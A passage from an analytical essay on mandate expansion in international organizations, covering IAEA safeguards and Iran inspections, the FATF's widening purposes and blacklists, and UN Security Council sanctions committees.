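North Korea soon resisted this wider reading. In February 1993 the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, asked for a special inspection of two North Korean sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. The board reported the case to the Security Council, which called on North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty. A 1994 deal with the United States froze the country's plutonium production and postponed the inspection, which never took place. North Korea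 left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The IAEA has not since demanded a special inspection of an unwilling state.

### What the agency could take and what it had to ask for

In October 1993 the General Conference asked for a review of the whole system. The staff responded with Programme 93+2, named for the year it began and the two years they expected it to take. Part I of their proposals contained measures the staff believed comprehensive safeguards agreements already allowed, and the board accepted it in June 1995. Part II needed new consent from each state. It became the Model Additional Protocol, a supplement to the safeguards agreement, and the board approved the protocol in May 1997.

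| | Usual practice before 1991 | Part I, under existing authority | Additional Protocol, where a state accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Accounts of declared material and designs of declared plants | More on closed plants and past activities; wider use of open sources | The whole fuel cycle from uranium mines to waste, including research without nuclear material and the making and export of special equipment |
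| Places | Agreed points in declared plants | The same places, sometimes without notice | Any building on a nuclear site, mines, and some places elsewhere |
| Samples | Nuclear material | Wipes of surfaces wherever inspectors already have access | Wipes at other places that the agency picks |

The wipes may have been the biggest technical improvement. An inspector rubs a surface with a cotton cloth, and a laboratory measures the uranium particles it picks up. Enrichment plants release these particles even when operators clean thoroughly, so a few of them can show that a plant has enriched uranium beyond the declared level.

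The Protocol gives inspectors much less than a right to go anywhere at any time. They normally give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours' when they are already at the site. They may not check a state's declarations mechanically, and the state can hide commercial secrets from them. If the state cannot admit them to a place outside its declared sites, it may try to meet their requirements at a place nearby.

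The staff drew the line between the two parts, relying on existing authority for wipe samples in declared plants but asking for new authority to go beyond those plants. They could have drawn it elsewhere. A comprehensive agreement gives the agency the right and the duty to ensure that safeguards apply to all nuclear material in a country. A lawyer could use the International Court of Justice's 1949 reasoning to argue that access to undeclared places is essential to that duty, and that the agency therefore has an implied right to it.

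They had a practical reason for caution. The UN could bring a claim for damages on its own, but inspectors need the state to grant them visas and let them into its sites. North Korea had just shown that a state can keep inspectors out if it disputes their authority. Implied powers therefore explain Part I reasonably well but hardly explain Part II, which each state was free to refuse.

The timing fits principal-agent theory better, since a shock brought governments together and they then asked for wider inspections. But six years passed between the discoveries in Iraq and the Protocol. Governments bargain harder when they expect to be inspected themselves than when they only fear another country, and the new measures would apply to every non-nuclear member, including countries such as Germany and Japan that had large civilian industries and trade secrets to protect.

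The staff also wrote the proposals, and they asked the board for only a minimal decision on the first half. In June 1995 they recommended that the board "take note" of the director general's plan for Part I. Mayhew explains that taking note usually counts as approval at the IAEA. It lets governments approve a measure without having to argue for it, but it also makes it easier for them to say later that they never agreed.

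### The state-level concept

When a country has both a comprehensive agreement and a Protocol in force, the agency can try to reach a conclusion about the country as a whole. If its staff find no sign of diversion or of undeclared material or activities, they draw what they call the broader conclusion. Reaching it for the first time usually takes four to ten years, and they have to renew it every year.

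In return, the state gets lighter routine inspections. Used reactor fuel, for example, is useless for a bomb until someone separates the plutonium. If the agency is confident that a country has no hidden reprocessing plant to do this, it can check the fuel less often.

Governments had asked for this work through the General Conference, which requested an integrated, cheaper system in 1998 and told the staff in 1999 to speed up. Australia became the first country under the new arrangement in 2001, and in March 2002 the board took note of a general framework. The term "state-level concept" first appeared in the agency's safeguards report for 2004. It means planning inspections and judging their results based on all of a state's nuclear activities and capabilities together.

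The agency's staff list the routes by which a particular state could obtain material for a bomb, such as diverting declared fuel, secretly irradiating uranium in a declared reactor, or building a hidden enrichment plant. They then direct inspections at the steps along those routes. This plan, called a state-level approach, differs from country to country, whereas the older criteria set out what to do at each kind of plant. The agency consults the country about inspections on its soil but does not show it the plan, which is an internal document.

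There was a good case for the change. Under the old criteria, inspectors spent much of their time in countries with a lot of declared material, such as Japan and Canada, while Iraq, which had declared little, got few visits. But after the change, the IAEA could treat two countries with identical reactors differently, for reasons that neither country could fully check.

States raised the objections at the board in June 2012. Russia complained that the secretariat was replacing a technical system with political judgement, and that the board had never approved this. Argentina, Brazil and Iran, among others, also had doubts. Some feared that foreign intelligence services would feed accusations to the agency. States without a Protocol suspected that the staff would use the concept to get what only the Protocol allows.

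Russia had little reason to worry about its own plants, because as a recognized nuclear power it accepts inspection only where it chooses. It was more probably concerned about American influence. In November 2011 the agency had published detailed allegations about weapons research in Iran, based partly on intelligence from member states, and Russia had criticized the report.

IAEA staff had been describing safeguards as "information-driven". The agency's advisers had preferred that phrase to "risk-informed", which they feared would sound subjective. But "information-driven" raised suspicions that unverified or irrelevant information would drive the agency's conclusions, and the agency has since dropped the phrase.

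The General Conference asked for an explanation. The director general, Yukiya Amano, delivered a report in 2013 and a supplement of more than 200 paragraphs in 2014. On paper, the two reports conceded that the concept would create no new rights or obligations for states or the agency, and that it would stay within the scope of each state's own agreement. Staff would not use it to obtain Protocol access from a state without a Protocol. They would judge differences between states by a closed list of six factors, such as the state's fuel cycle and its record of cooperation, and would consult each state on inspections. The board took note in September 2014. The concept survived, and governments were still arguing about it when Mayhew wrote in 2020.

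Governments had wanted the change. The General Conference had requested such a system more than once, and in 2001 it had welcomed conclusions that drew on all the information available to the agency. Russia belonged to the bodies that made these decisions. In principal-agent terms, the change was mostly not agency slack, because the staff were using discretion that governments had granted them.

The complaint is stronger about which states were covered. The 2002 framework concerned states that had a Protocol and a clean broader conclusion. By 2012 the secretariat meant to plan in the same way for every state, including those that had refused the Protocol, and no board decision had clearly authorized that step. This looks like mild slippage, because the staff were acting against some of their principals but had the support of others, including the United States and its allies.

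Both theories of staff behaviour fit part of this episode. Specialists developed the idea slowly, within their own field and in fairly quiet years, as Barnett and Finnemore would expect. But once governments objected in public, the staff spent two years explaining themselves and accepted written limits, which they would hardly have needed to do if their authority had been largely independent of governments. The critics seem to have lacked the support on the board to reverse the change, and had to settle for restricting it.

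### What states refused or took back

Some proposals for expansion failed. In 2005, at American urging, the board set up a committee to recommend ways of strengthening safeguards and gave it two years. Its members could not agree on any recommendations, and the board let it lapse in 2007. Libya's recent admission of a secret weapons programme and the exposure of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's black market in centrifuges had caused alarm. But the invasion of Iraq had made many governments suspicious of American warnings about hidden weapons. A shock evidently does little to expand an agency's powers if governments disagree about the remedy.

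The board did tighten one rule in 2005, the "small quantities protocol," which had excused many countries with little or no nuclear material from most reporting and inspection. It removed much of the exemption from the standard text, but the revision binds a country only when that country accepts it. For 2024 the IAEA could draw conclusions for 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards, but not for the other 15, which still had the old text.

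In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images.

The agency has not yet reached its broader conclusion for many of the states that have both agreements. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), which responds to the agency's safeguards report for 2025, counts 75 states with that conclusion and 63 more that have both agreements but are still under evaluation. The total of 138 is one more than at the end of 2024. For the 63, the staff cannot yet say that they see no sign of anything hidden.

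A further 45 or so states have a comprehensive agreement but no Protocol. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* puts the number at 47 for the end of 2024. In these countries the agency can confirm that declared material is still in peaceful use, but it cannot give the same assurance about undeclared material. Brazil has long refused a Protocol, arguing that states without nuclear weapons should not take on more duties while the nuclear powers keep their arsenals. Better inspection methods do not answer this objection, because it concerns the bargain behind the NPT.

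Money is a less visible limit on inspections, which depend heavily on members' compulsory contributions. Some members, including the United States, the largest contributor, often pay late, and directors general have repeatedly warned of cash shortages.

Iran has gone furthest in withdrawing access it once gave. It signed the Protocol in December 2003 and applied it without ratifying it, then stopped in February 2006. It started again in 2016 under its nuclear deal with the major powers and stopped again in February 2021, after the United States had left that deal. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that the second stop ended Protocol visits in Iran and cut off inspectors' access to the workshops that make and assemble centrifuges, so the agency cannot say how many centrifuges Iran has.

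In the same month, Iran stopped following a rule that requires states to hand over the design of a new nuclear plant as soon as they decide to build it. The board had adopted the rule after the discoveries in Iraq, replacing a version that required the design only 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive. The IAEA considers the newer rule binding and says that, among countries with a comprehensive agreement and significant nuclear activities, only Iran does not apply it.

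Ordinary inspections continued until June 2025. On 12 June the board found that Iran had breached its safeguards agreement. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation.

An agreement signed in Cairo in September 2025 let inspectors return, and by November they had inspected many of the undamaged sites, according to the IAEA (2025). On 20 November, after UN sanctions had come back into force, the IAEA's board demanded detailed reports on Iran's uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement over the same day. Iran still admitted inspectors to undamaged sites for a time, according to the IAEA (2026). New American and Israeli attacks on 28 February 2026 stopped inspections again.

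Since those attacks, the agency has reported inspections in Iran only at the Bushehr nuclear power station, in June and September. An interim accord between Iran and the United States in June seemed to provide for more. Kelly (2026), in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, quotes the current director general, Rafael Grossi, as saying that the accord required inspections. Two days earlier, an Iranian deputy foreign minister had said that none were planned.

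So far, events have matched the minister's version. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that by 19 November inspectors had still not seen any of the bombed sites. Since June 2025, the agency has been unable to verify 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which is a short step from weapons grade and enough for up to ten bombs. It also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that inspectors were due to visit the day the bombing began.

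In November 2026, Iran said it remained committed to safeguards but could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening further attacks, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked the IAEA to keep what it learns confidential. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, argues in Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) that blaming Iran for the disruption reverses cause and effect. The IAEA replies that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

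The agency has the better legal argument, but Iran's fear is easy to understand, because a full account of where its uranium is would be very useful to anyone planning to bomb it. Inspection depends on a state believing that it is safer with inspectors than without them, and the attacks weakened that belief.

None of this repealed any rules. The board's demands on Iran grew between June 2025 and late 2026, while the inspectors' access shrank to one power station.

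Satellite images have held up better than the inspectors' other methods. In early 2026, IAEA staff used them to spot regular traffic at the tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium. Critics of the state-level concept especially distrusted information gathered from outside a country, which is also the kind a government finds hardest to block.

### More means and reach, for the same purpose

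Apart from these reversals, nearly all the growth was in reach (more plants and countries) or means (better information and wider access). In 1995, the NPT's members also extended its initial 25-year term indefinitely. This removed the time limit on inspections, because a comprehensive agreement lasts as long as the state stays in the treaty.

The purpose of safeguards has, if anything, narrowed. The 1957 statute was meant to keep nuclear assistance from serving "any military purpose", while safeguards under the NPT are meant only to prevent its use in nuclear weapons and other nuclear explosives. A state may therefore take uranium out of safeguards to fuel a submarine, under arrangements it must agree with the agency.

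Iran comes closest to an exception. The Security Council ordered it to suspend enrichment, which the NPT does not forbid, and asked the IAEA to check. Inspectors were therefore checking whether one country was obeying an order, as well as looking for diverted material. But the order was still meant to prevent Iran from building a bomb. Outside safeguards, the agency did more after September 2001 to help governments protect nuclear material from terrorists, which is closer to a new purpose. But that work is mostly advice and training for states that want it, and it gives inspectors no extra powers.

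The IAEA's purpose probably stayed the same largely because the materials it inspects are rare, and an inspector trained to measure enriched uranium or plutonium has no particular grounds for inspecting anything else. The agreements also define what the agency inspects by material, which is harder to reinterpret than a word like "security".

The Protocol goes a little beyond nuclear material, since states that accept it must also report on companies that make certain equipment, such as centrifuge rotor tubes. States do not have to report on companies that make similar tubes for other uses. The board can add equipment to the list on expert advice, without each state ratifying the change, but it does not seem to have done so in almost thirty years.

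## The Financial Action Task Force: new purposes for a standing blacklist

Almost every crime committed for profit leaves someone with money to hide, so a body that fights money laundering can find reasons to involve itself in nearly any crime. The FATF began with drug trafficking in 1989 and has since taken on terrorism, nuclear proliferation, tax crime and, most recently, online fraud. Of the three older bodies, it is the clearest example of an expanding purpose.

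### From drug money to online fraud

The G7 leaders set up the FATF at their Paris summit in July 1989. The UN had estimated the world's drug trafficking proceeds for 1987 at $300 billion, and governments tended to lose track of the money once it crossed a border. According to FATF's official thirtieth-anniversary history, *Financial Action Task Force* (2019), the sixteen founding members were the G7 countries, the European Commission and eight other states. These included Switzerland and Luxembourg, both known for bank secrecy. Within a year the members had agreed on forty recommendations, in which they asked countries to make laundering drug money a crime and banks to identify their customers.

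The task force took on its first new purpose in 1996, without any dramatic event to prompt it, when its members revised the recommendations and asked countries to punish the laundering of money from serious crimes in general. They did this for a practical reason. Under a law limited to drug money, a prosecutor has to prove that the cash came from drugs, and a bank clerk looking at a suspicious deposit can't tell whether it did. The 1990 text had already invited countries to consider a wider offence, so this step was hardly "mission creep". The revision also required banks to report suspicious transactions, as most members already did in their own laws.

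The FATF took on terrorist financing much faster. In early October 2001 the G7's finance ministers asked for a special meeting, and by the end of the month, seven weeks after the September 11 attacks, the FATF had issued eight special recommendations. Countries were to make the financing of terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and review their laws on charities. The Security Council had already ordered some of these measures in Resolution 1373. *The Merging of the Anti-Money Laundering and Counter-Terrorism* (Zagaris, 2004) describes how executive orders and the Patriot Act joined the two fields in US law.

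The old methods suited the new purpose badly. Launderers try to make the proceeds of crime look legal, whereas someone who pays for terrorism may start with an honest salary. The sums are also much smaller. The FATF's history estimates that the September 11 attackers spent $500,000 on their plans, while Pablo Escobar's drug cartel took in about $420 million a week. Banks that had been looking for large criminal sums now had to notice payments of a few thousand dollars.

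In 2003 the members extended many of the banks' duties to casinos, estate agents, jewellers, lawyers and accountants. This expansion of reach followed from the earlier rules, because launderers who can't use banks turn to other businesses.

The members rewrote all the recommendations in 2012 and added two subjects. One was the financing of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. The Security Council had been pressing governments on this since Resolution 1540, and the Iranian and North Korean programmes made it urgent. At first the new rule only required countries to freeze the assets of people and firms on the Council's sanctions lists for those two programmes. In 2020 the members extended it to require governments and banks to assess the risk that someone will evade those sanctions.

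The other subject was tax crime. After the financial crisis of 2008, governments short of revenue pursued tax evasion through the G20, a forum of large economies. The FATF then added serious tax offences to the crimes whose proceeds count as dirty money, so banks had to start reporting suspected tax fraud by their customers. Switzerland could have blocked the change but accepted it, and its amended law took effect in 2016.

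FATF experts studied virtual currencies in 2014, but the members changed the rules only after the bitcoin boom of 2017, when the G20 asked how the standards applied to crypto-assets. They extended the standards to virtual assets in October 2018 and settled the details in June 2019, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Targeted update on implementation of the FATF standards on virtual assets* (2023). Crypto exchanges must now identify their customers and pass on the sender's and recipient's names with a transfer, as banks do. In October 2026 the FATF decided to review the places with the most significant virtual-asset business and plans to publish the first results in June 2027, according to the Taiwanese outlet 品傳媒's *FATF啟動虛擬資產重點審查 2027年6月起公布結果、灰名單減至18國* (2026).

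The FATF's latest target is fraud. In April 2026 ministers promised to use all the FATF's tools against it, including against organized scam centres and the misuse of artificial intelligence (*Ministerial Declaration of the Financial Action Task Force*, 2026). In November the FATF suggested new ways to disrupt scam compounds (Muncaster, *Anti-Money Laundering Watchdog FATF Targets Scam Compounds*, 2026). These compounds are guarded sites, many of them in South-East Asia, where gangs cheat people online, often using trafficked workers.

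Formally this is only a change of priorities, because fraud had long been on the list of crimes behind laundering. Most of the FATF's demands on a country concern its laws and its supervision of banks. But in October 2026 the FATF also pressed Myanmar to deal with the scams themselves, according to *International cooperation* (2026), a summary by the Finnish financial regulator Finanssivalvonta. That is closer to asking a government to reduce a particular crime than to asking it to watch for money laundering.

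Governments asked for most of these additions, usually after a shock, as principal-agent theory would predict. The FATF's rules make it unlikely that the secretariat would act independently of its members. Under the *Mandate of the Financial Action Task Force* (2019), members decide everything by consensus, and the staff act on the instructions of a president from a member government. The secretariat grew from three people at the start to 50 in 2019, and to 65 by 2022 according to CNAS (2022), an American think tank.

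Specialists still had a good deal of influence. They had published studies of proliferation financing and virtual currencies years before the members adopted rules on either. But many of these specialists work for the member governments, mainly in finance ministries and police forces, so it is hard to separate the principal from the agent. A finance ministry can agree in Paris to a standard that other ministries at home might have resisted, then present it to them as an international commitment.

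The presidency also brings in new topics, because each president proposes priorities for the members to approve. Mexico, which held the post until June 2026, chose wider access to banking, and Britain has chosen fraud. The priorities must stay within the mandate, but a new president has little reason to spend a term on the previous president's subject.

### The end of the fixed terms

For thirty years the FATF had, in effect, a sunset clause. Its members renewed the mandate for five years at a time in the 1990s, and for eight years in 2004 and again in 2012. They decided by consensus, so any one member could have closed the FATF by refusing to renew, but none did.

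As Barnett and Finnemore would expect, the FATF's members did not return to their old preferences once the alarm had passed, unlike the lenient government in the two-member model. Between renewals they had passed laws, trained investigators and set up financial intelligence units, the offices that receive banks' reports of suspicious transactions. Closing the FATF would have left them with most of the costs and less cooperation from other countries.

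In April 2019 the ministers made the mandate open-ended. The FATF's president, the American official Marshall Billingslea, made the case for this in *FATF Ministerial Meeting* (Billingslea, 2019). He pointed out that the FATF had publicly named 69 jurisdictions in recent years and that 55 of them had since made the necessary reforms. He also noted that the evaluations were incomplete and that results were weaker outside the membership. Good and poor results thus both counted in favour of continuing, and it is hard to think of a finding that would have counted in favour of closing.

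The ministers asked for regular meetings in return. Billingslea's speech proposed one every four years, and they decided on every two. They can also review the mandate when they think it necessary. But since 2019 the FATF no longer ends if its members do nothing, and under the consensus rule a single member can probably keep it open.

The 2019 text also gives the members wide scope to expand the FATF's work. Its stated objective is to protect financial systems and the broader economy, which is far broader than keeping drug money out of banks. The members may respond to new threats to the financial system identified by the Security Council, the G20 or "the FATF itself". They may also take on new tasks within the mandate if the FATF has something particular to contribute and doesn't duplicate the work of others. No outside body checks whether a new task meets those conditions.

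### How the FATF enforces rules that bind nobody

The mandate expressly creates no legal rights or obligations, so no parliament has to ratify an expansion. This makes expansion easy, an advantage the IAEA did not have with its Additional Protocol. When the ministers' 2026 declaration on fraud was ready, EU governments took two days to authorize the European Commission, by written procedure, to sign it as a "non-binding instrument" (Council of the European Union's *Ministerial Declaration of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF)* (2026)).

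Countries that ignore the recommendations still run a risk. The process goes roughly like this:

1. The members agree on a recommendation, and governments write it into national law.
2. Experts from other countries visit and write a "mutual evaluation". They grade the country on each of the forty recommendations and on eleven practical results, such as whether investigators make use of the banks' reports.
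3. A country with poor grades usually gets about a year to improve.
4. If it doesn't improve enough, the FATF puts it on a public list, normally with a plan of action and deadlines.
5. National regulators pass the list on to banks, and banks and investors decide what to do about it.

The second step has become more demanding. The FATF started with self-assessment in 1991 and soon moved to visits by experts. By the early 2000s, most countries had the right laws, but many had taken what the FATF's history calls a "tick-box approach". Since 2013, evaluators have therefore also judged whether the laws work. In the current round, a country gets a list of the main things to fix within three years (FATF 2026). This is an expansion of means, since officials from other countries now examine how police and prosecutors do their jobs.

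Nine regional bodies carry out the same evaluations outside the FATF's membership, and the IMF and the World Bank had adopted its method by 2004. As a result, an organization of 38 members was setting rules for 205 jurisdictions by 2019. Non-members can comment on draft evaluations and follow the meetings through their regional bodies, but the members decide by consensus without them. The FATF has begun to give non-members a little more say. In June 2026 it launched an advisory group for the heads of the regional bodies, and some non-members, such as Nigeria and Jamaica, now attend as guests.

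In 2019 the Security Council also made one of the FATF's standards binding. Resolution 2462 requires every country to criminalize terrorist financing even when the money has no known link to a particular attack.

The public list is older than the present procedure. In June 2000 the FATF named fifteen "non-cooperative" countries and territories, none of them members. They included Russia, which joined in 2003, and Israel, which joined in 2018. Many governments resented a small club that judged outsiders by rules they had not helped to write. In 2002 the IMF, where those governments are represented, made its cooperation conditional on a halt to new rounds of listing. The FATF removed the last name in 2006, but after the financial crisis the G20 asked for a new public list by February 2010, and the FATF has published one ever since.

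The FATF now has two lists, a black list and a grey list, and it makes different requests for different countries on the black list. 品傳媒 reported that the grey list shrank from 22 countries to 18 in October 2026.

| List | Who was on it in October 2026 | What the FATF asks other countries to do |
|---|---|---|
| Black list, with countermeasures | North Korea and Iran | For North Korea, end banking ties and close branches of its banks; for Iran, take measures such as restricting new branches |
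| Black list, without countermeasures | Myanmar | Make extra checks on business with the country, without holding up aid or money that migrants send home |
| Grey list | 18 countries, including Vietnam | Take the FATF's findings into account; no extra checks required |

Governments then turn these requests into instructions. HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026), for example, informs British firms of the October changes and covers the checks they must make on customers in high-risk countries.

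The FATF's demands on a listed country can extend to its primary legislation. According to Finanssivalvonta, the FATF wants Iran to remove any exceptions from its terrorist financing law that the standards do not allow. Iran has completed less than half of the action plan it received in 2016. Blacklisting has less effect on a country like Iran, which is already under heavy American sanctions and has few foreign investors left to lose.

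### What happens to a listed country

The political scientist Julia Morse gives the most influential account of the list's power in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019). She argues that banks and investors treat the list as information about risk and may move their money out of a listed country, which gives its government a reason to comply. This works only if the banks and investors trust the FATF's judgement and the country competes for foreign capital. Morse compared how soon listed and unlisted countries passed laws against terrorist financing that met the FATF's standard. Listed countries did so sooner, especially those that depended more on international finance.

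According to UCLA's *The Bankers' Blacklist*, her later book adds that as foreign banks reduce their lending, the country's own banks start to lobby for the laws the FATF wants. Thailand's experience fits this account. In February 2012 the FATF moved Thailand to its more serious list because it had not kept its promises. Thailand passed two of the missing laws early in 2013 and was off both lists by June.

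*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, by the IMF economists Kida and Paetzold (2021), found that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP, and direct investment alone by 3.0% of GDP. The paper used data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. Listed countries often have other troubles that deter investors, so a simple comparison with unlisted countries would overstate the list's effect. To correct for this, Kida and Paetzold controlled for the factors that an algorithm picked as the best predictors of capital flows and of listing.

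Those are very large effects for a list that doesn't require anyone to act. But the method can adjust only for measured factors, so if a banking scandal both scares investors and draws the FATF's attention, the estimate may include some of the scandal's effect.

*Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a study published by the Inter-American Development Bank in April 2026, looks for a sudden change in inflows at the moment of listing. It found an immediate fall of only 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. A smaller figure is to be expected, because investors can read a bad evaluation long before the listing and some will already have left. After a country comes off the list, only 40% to 70% of the loss returns. A foreign bank that has closed its accounts with local banks may not think reopening them is worth the trouble.

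Some researchers doubt that market pressure causes listed countries to reform at all. *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2021), a conference draft, reports results that count against Morse's explanation, as some earlier findings did. Governments may reform for other reasons, such as a finance minister's embarrassment or fear that the US Treasury or a foreign lender will take a harder line. There is better evidence that listed countries change their laws than there is about their reasons.

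The studies of capital flows also do not establish that the list works as intended, because total inflows do not distinguish dirty money from legitimate investment. A fall in inflows is a success if the lost money is dirty, but if a pension fund decides not to invest in a factory, the country's workers suffer for the failings of its regulators.

The list matters for mandate expansion because members can use it to enforce whatever they put into the standards. A separate agency against proliferation financing or crypto laundering would have needed its own staff, inspections and penalties, and governments might have balked at the cost. The FATF only had to add a paragraph to its standards, which it could enforce with the evaluators and list it already had.

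### Lost bank accounts and closed charities

A bank may face a large fine for handling dirty money but loses only a little business by turning away an honest customer. Many banks have therefore dropped whole groups of customers, such as charities that work in war zones, money-transfer firms, or all the banks of a small country, a practice called de-risking. The number of banks active in correspondent banking, where one bank makes payments abroad for another, fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, according to the Bank for International Settlements.

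In 2013 Barclays told most of its money-transfer customers that it would close their accounts. One of them was Dahabshiil, a main channel for money that Somalis abroad send to their families. Barclays was probably reacting less to the FATF's rules than to the $1.9 billion that American authorities had fined HSBC a few months earlier for failures over money laundering and sanctions.

The FATF has long warned against such blanket decisions, partly because people without bank accounts turn to unsupervised channels. But it has little power over a bank's calculation. Even if it asks governments to tell banks to weigh each case, a cautious bank will still find it cheaper to refuse.

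Governments have also used the standards against their critics, mainly through the rule on charities. In the 2001 version of that rule, now Recommendation 8, the task force described non-profit organizations as "particularly vulnerable" to abuse by terrorists and asked countries to review their laws. A government that wanted to control independent groups could then say that an international body required the controls.

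Turkey passed a law in December 2020, a year after the FATF published a critical evaluation of the country. The law's title referred to the financing of weapons of mass destruction, but it also allowed the interior minister to suspend association officers who were on trial for terrorism. Turkish prosecutors have brought terrorism charges against many journalists and human rights activists. The FATF still put Turkey on the grey list in 2021.

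Nicaragua's government used rules against money laundering and terrorist financing to help justify closing well over a thousand charities and associations in 2022. The FATF said publicly that it was worried about misuse of its standards. In October of that year, it took Nicaragua off the grey list because the country had completed its action plan.

Russia is an example from within the FATF's membership. In its 2019 history, the FATF praised the Russian authorities for breaking up a terrorist fundraising scheme in 2014 and freezing more than 200 electronic wallets, cards and accounts. In January 2022 Russia's financial intelligence agency put the opposition leader Alexei Navalny on its register of terrorists and extremists. Russian banks must freeze the accounts of anyone on the register. The FATF suspended Russia in February 2023 over the invasion of Ukraine, not over Navalny's listing.

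These are cases of abuse by governments rather than expansion by the FATF. Several of those governments would have gone after their opponents without the FATF, but the expansion of 2001 gave them a better excuse. Inspecting a human rights group would have been difficult to justify under a rule about drug money. As long as evaluators mostly looked for gaps in the law, a government could also expect more trouble for a weak law than for a harsh one.

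### Corrections

The FATF has changed several of these rules. In 2016 it dropped the claim that charities as a whole are particularly vulnerable. In 2021 it began a review of the unintended consequences of its standards and identified four: de-risking, the exclusion of poor people from banking, undue targeting of charities, and violations of human rights such as the right to a fair hearing. In late 2023 it revised Recommendation 8, which now requires countries to identify which charities are at risk and limit their measures to those.

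Other corrections concern poor countries and poor customers. In October 2024 the FATF changed its listing criteria to focus on countries with larger financial sectors and mostly leave the least developed ones alone. In 2025 it revised Recommendation 1 to encourage simpler checks where the risk is low, so that someone without a passport or a fixed address can more easily open a basic account. The FATF announced that in June 2026 it changed Recommendation 6, on freezing terrorists' assets, so that sanctions do not block humanitarian aid. This came three and a half years after the Security Council agreed on a general exemption for such aid in December 2022.

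The members added terrorist financing to their mandate in seven weeks, but they took fifteen years to drop the sentence about charities and another seven to finish the revision. The difference is partly reasonable, since side effects take time to appear and more time to document. But the attack on New York also frightened finance ministers everywhere at once, while the people who lost their accounts or their charities were not represented at the meetings. The FATF eventually listened to them, though no court or treaty forced it to. Its corrections narrowed how the rules apply but did not remove any of its purposes.

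### Does any of this reduce crime?

Critics complain that the FATF kept taking on new crimes before anyone had shown that its methods worked against the old ones. In October 2026 about 170 people from banks, public authorities and campaign groups met in Vilnius to discuss financial crime. Their own summary, GCFFC's *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026), concedes that firms spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on compliance, that governments confiscate little, and that no one measures how much crime the system prevents. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized about 0.2% of the criminal money that passed through the financial system.

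The FATF's effect on money laundering is hard to measure because nobody knows how much money criminals launder. In 1998 the head of the IMF, Michel Camdessus, put the consensus estimate at 2% to 5% of the world's GDP. Even if the FATF had halved laundering from 5% to 2.5% of GDP, the new figure would still have been within that range.

Defenders reply that low confiscations are weak evidence of failure, because criminals who find banks too risky leave nothing to confiscate. They add that before 1989 most countries did not treat laundering as a crime, and police could not follow money abroad. Both points are fair. The FATF's history also gives examples of results. Spain won eight times as many laundering convictions in 2015 as in 2002, and Belgium cut its VAT fraud losses from an estimated €1.1 billion in 2001 to €18.5 million after it set up a special unit.

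However, convictions may rise because of better policing, more laundering or a wider definition of the crime, and that definition had widened considerably by 2015. The Belgian evidence is stronger because it measures the crime itself. But a special unit might have achieved the same result without the FATF, and one country with no comparison can't show whether it would have.

By 2019, the FATF's own evaluators had found no country highly effective at preventing criminals from hiding behind companies and trusts, and had given 44% of countries the lowest grade. FATF members have required countries to identify the real owners of companies since 2003. Over the next sixteen years, they took on proliferation financing, tax crime and virtual assets, while the problem of hidden ownership remained largely unsolved.

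The defenders' argument justifies keeping the system, since it would be reckless to close it just because no one has measured its benefits. The argument is weaker support for giving the system new purposes, because the members could have asked for evidence each time they added one and did not. Countries joined and left the lists at different times, so researchers could have compared how fraud or drug prices changed in each. The best-known studies have looked at laws and capital flows instead.

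Some of the pressure for more expansion comes from outside governments. The participants in Vilnius accepted that the system must show its results, but they also complained that some problems with crypto-assets fall outside everyone's mandate, and that governments give too little attention to money from environmental crime and to the financing of atrocities.

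## Security Council sanctions committees: binding orders on persons and on all states

Unlike the FATF, the Security Council can give binding orders. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, once the Council finds a threat to international peace, it can impose measures that all UN members have promised to carry out, even where they conflict with another treaty. A decision needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto it.

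For most of its history the Council used this power against particular governments or armed movements. Between 1999 and 2004 it began to punish individuals anywhere in the world and to tell every country what laws to pass. It later softened its treatment of individuals but kept making law, so the two practices are useful for studying why only some expansions last.

### How a name gets on a list

Sanctions against named people usually work like this:

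1. The Council adopts a Chapter VII resolution that sets out the sanctions and the kind of conduct that can lead to them.
2. It creates a committee on which all fifteen Council members sit.
3. A government proposes a name and gives its reasons. The name goes on the list unless a committee member objects before a deadline.
4. National authorities freeze the person's assets and usually also refuse them entry.
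5. A panel of independent experts, appointed for a fixed term, investigates violations and reports back.

Committees decide by consensus, so an elected member such as Somalia can block a name as easily as the United States can. However, silence counts as consent, which weakens this restraint on listing. In the autumn of 2001, members of the al-Qaida committee had only 48 hours to object, and few governments wanted to be seen protecting a terrorist suspect. The consensus rule also made it very hard to get off the list, because the government that had proposed a name could block its removal indefinitely.

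Most of these committees have not expanded. The Council has created about thirty sanctions regimes since 1966 and has ended roughly half of them. It lifted sanctions on Southern Rhodesia in 1979, on South Africa in 1994, and on Liberia in 2016, long after the country's civil wars. Each of those regimes concerned one country, and a peace agreement or an election could settle whether the reason for the sanctions still existed, but it is harder to say what would settle that for a list of terrorists.

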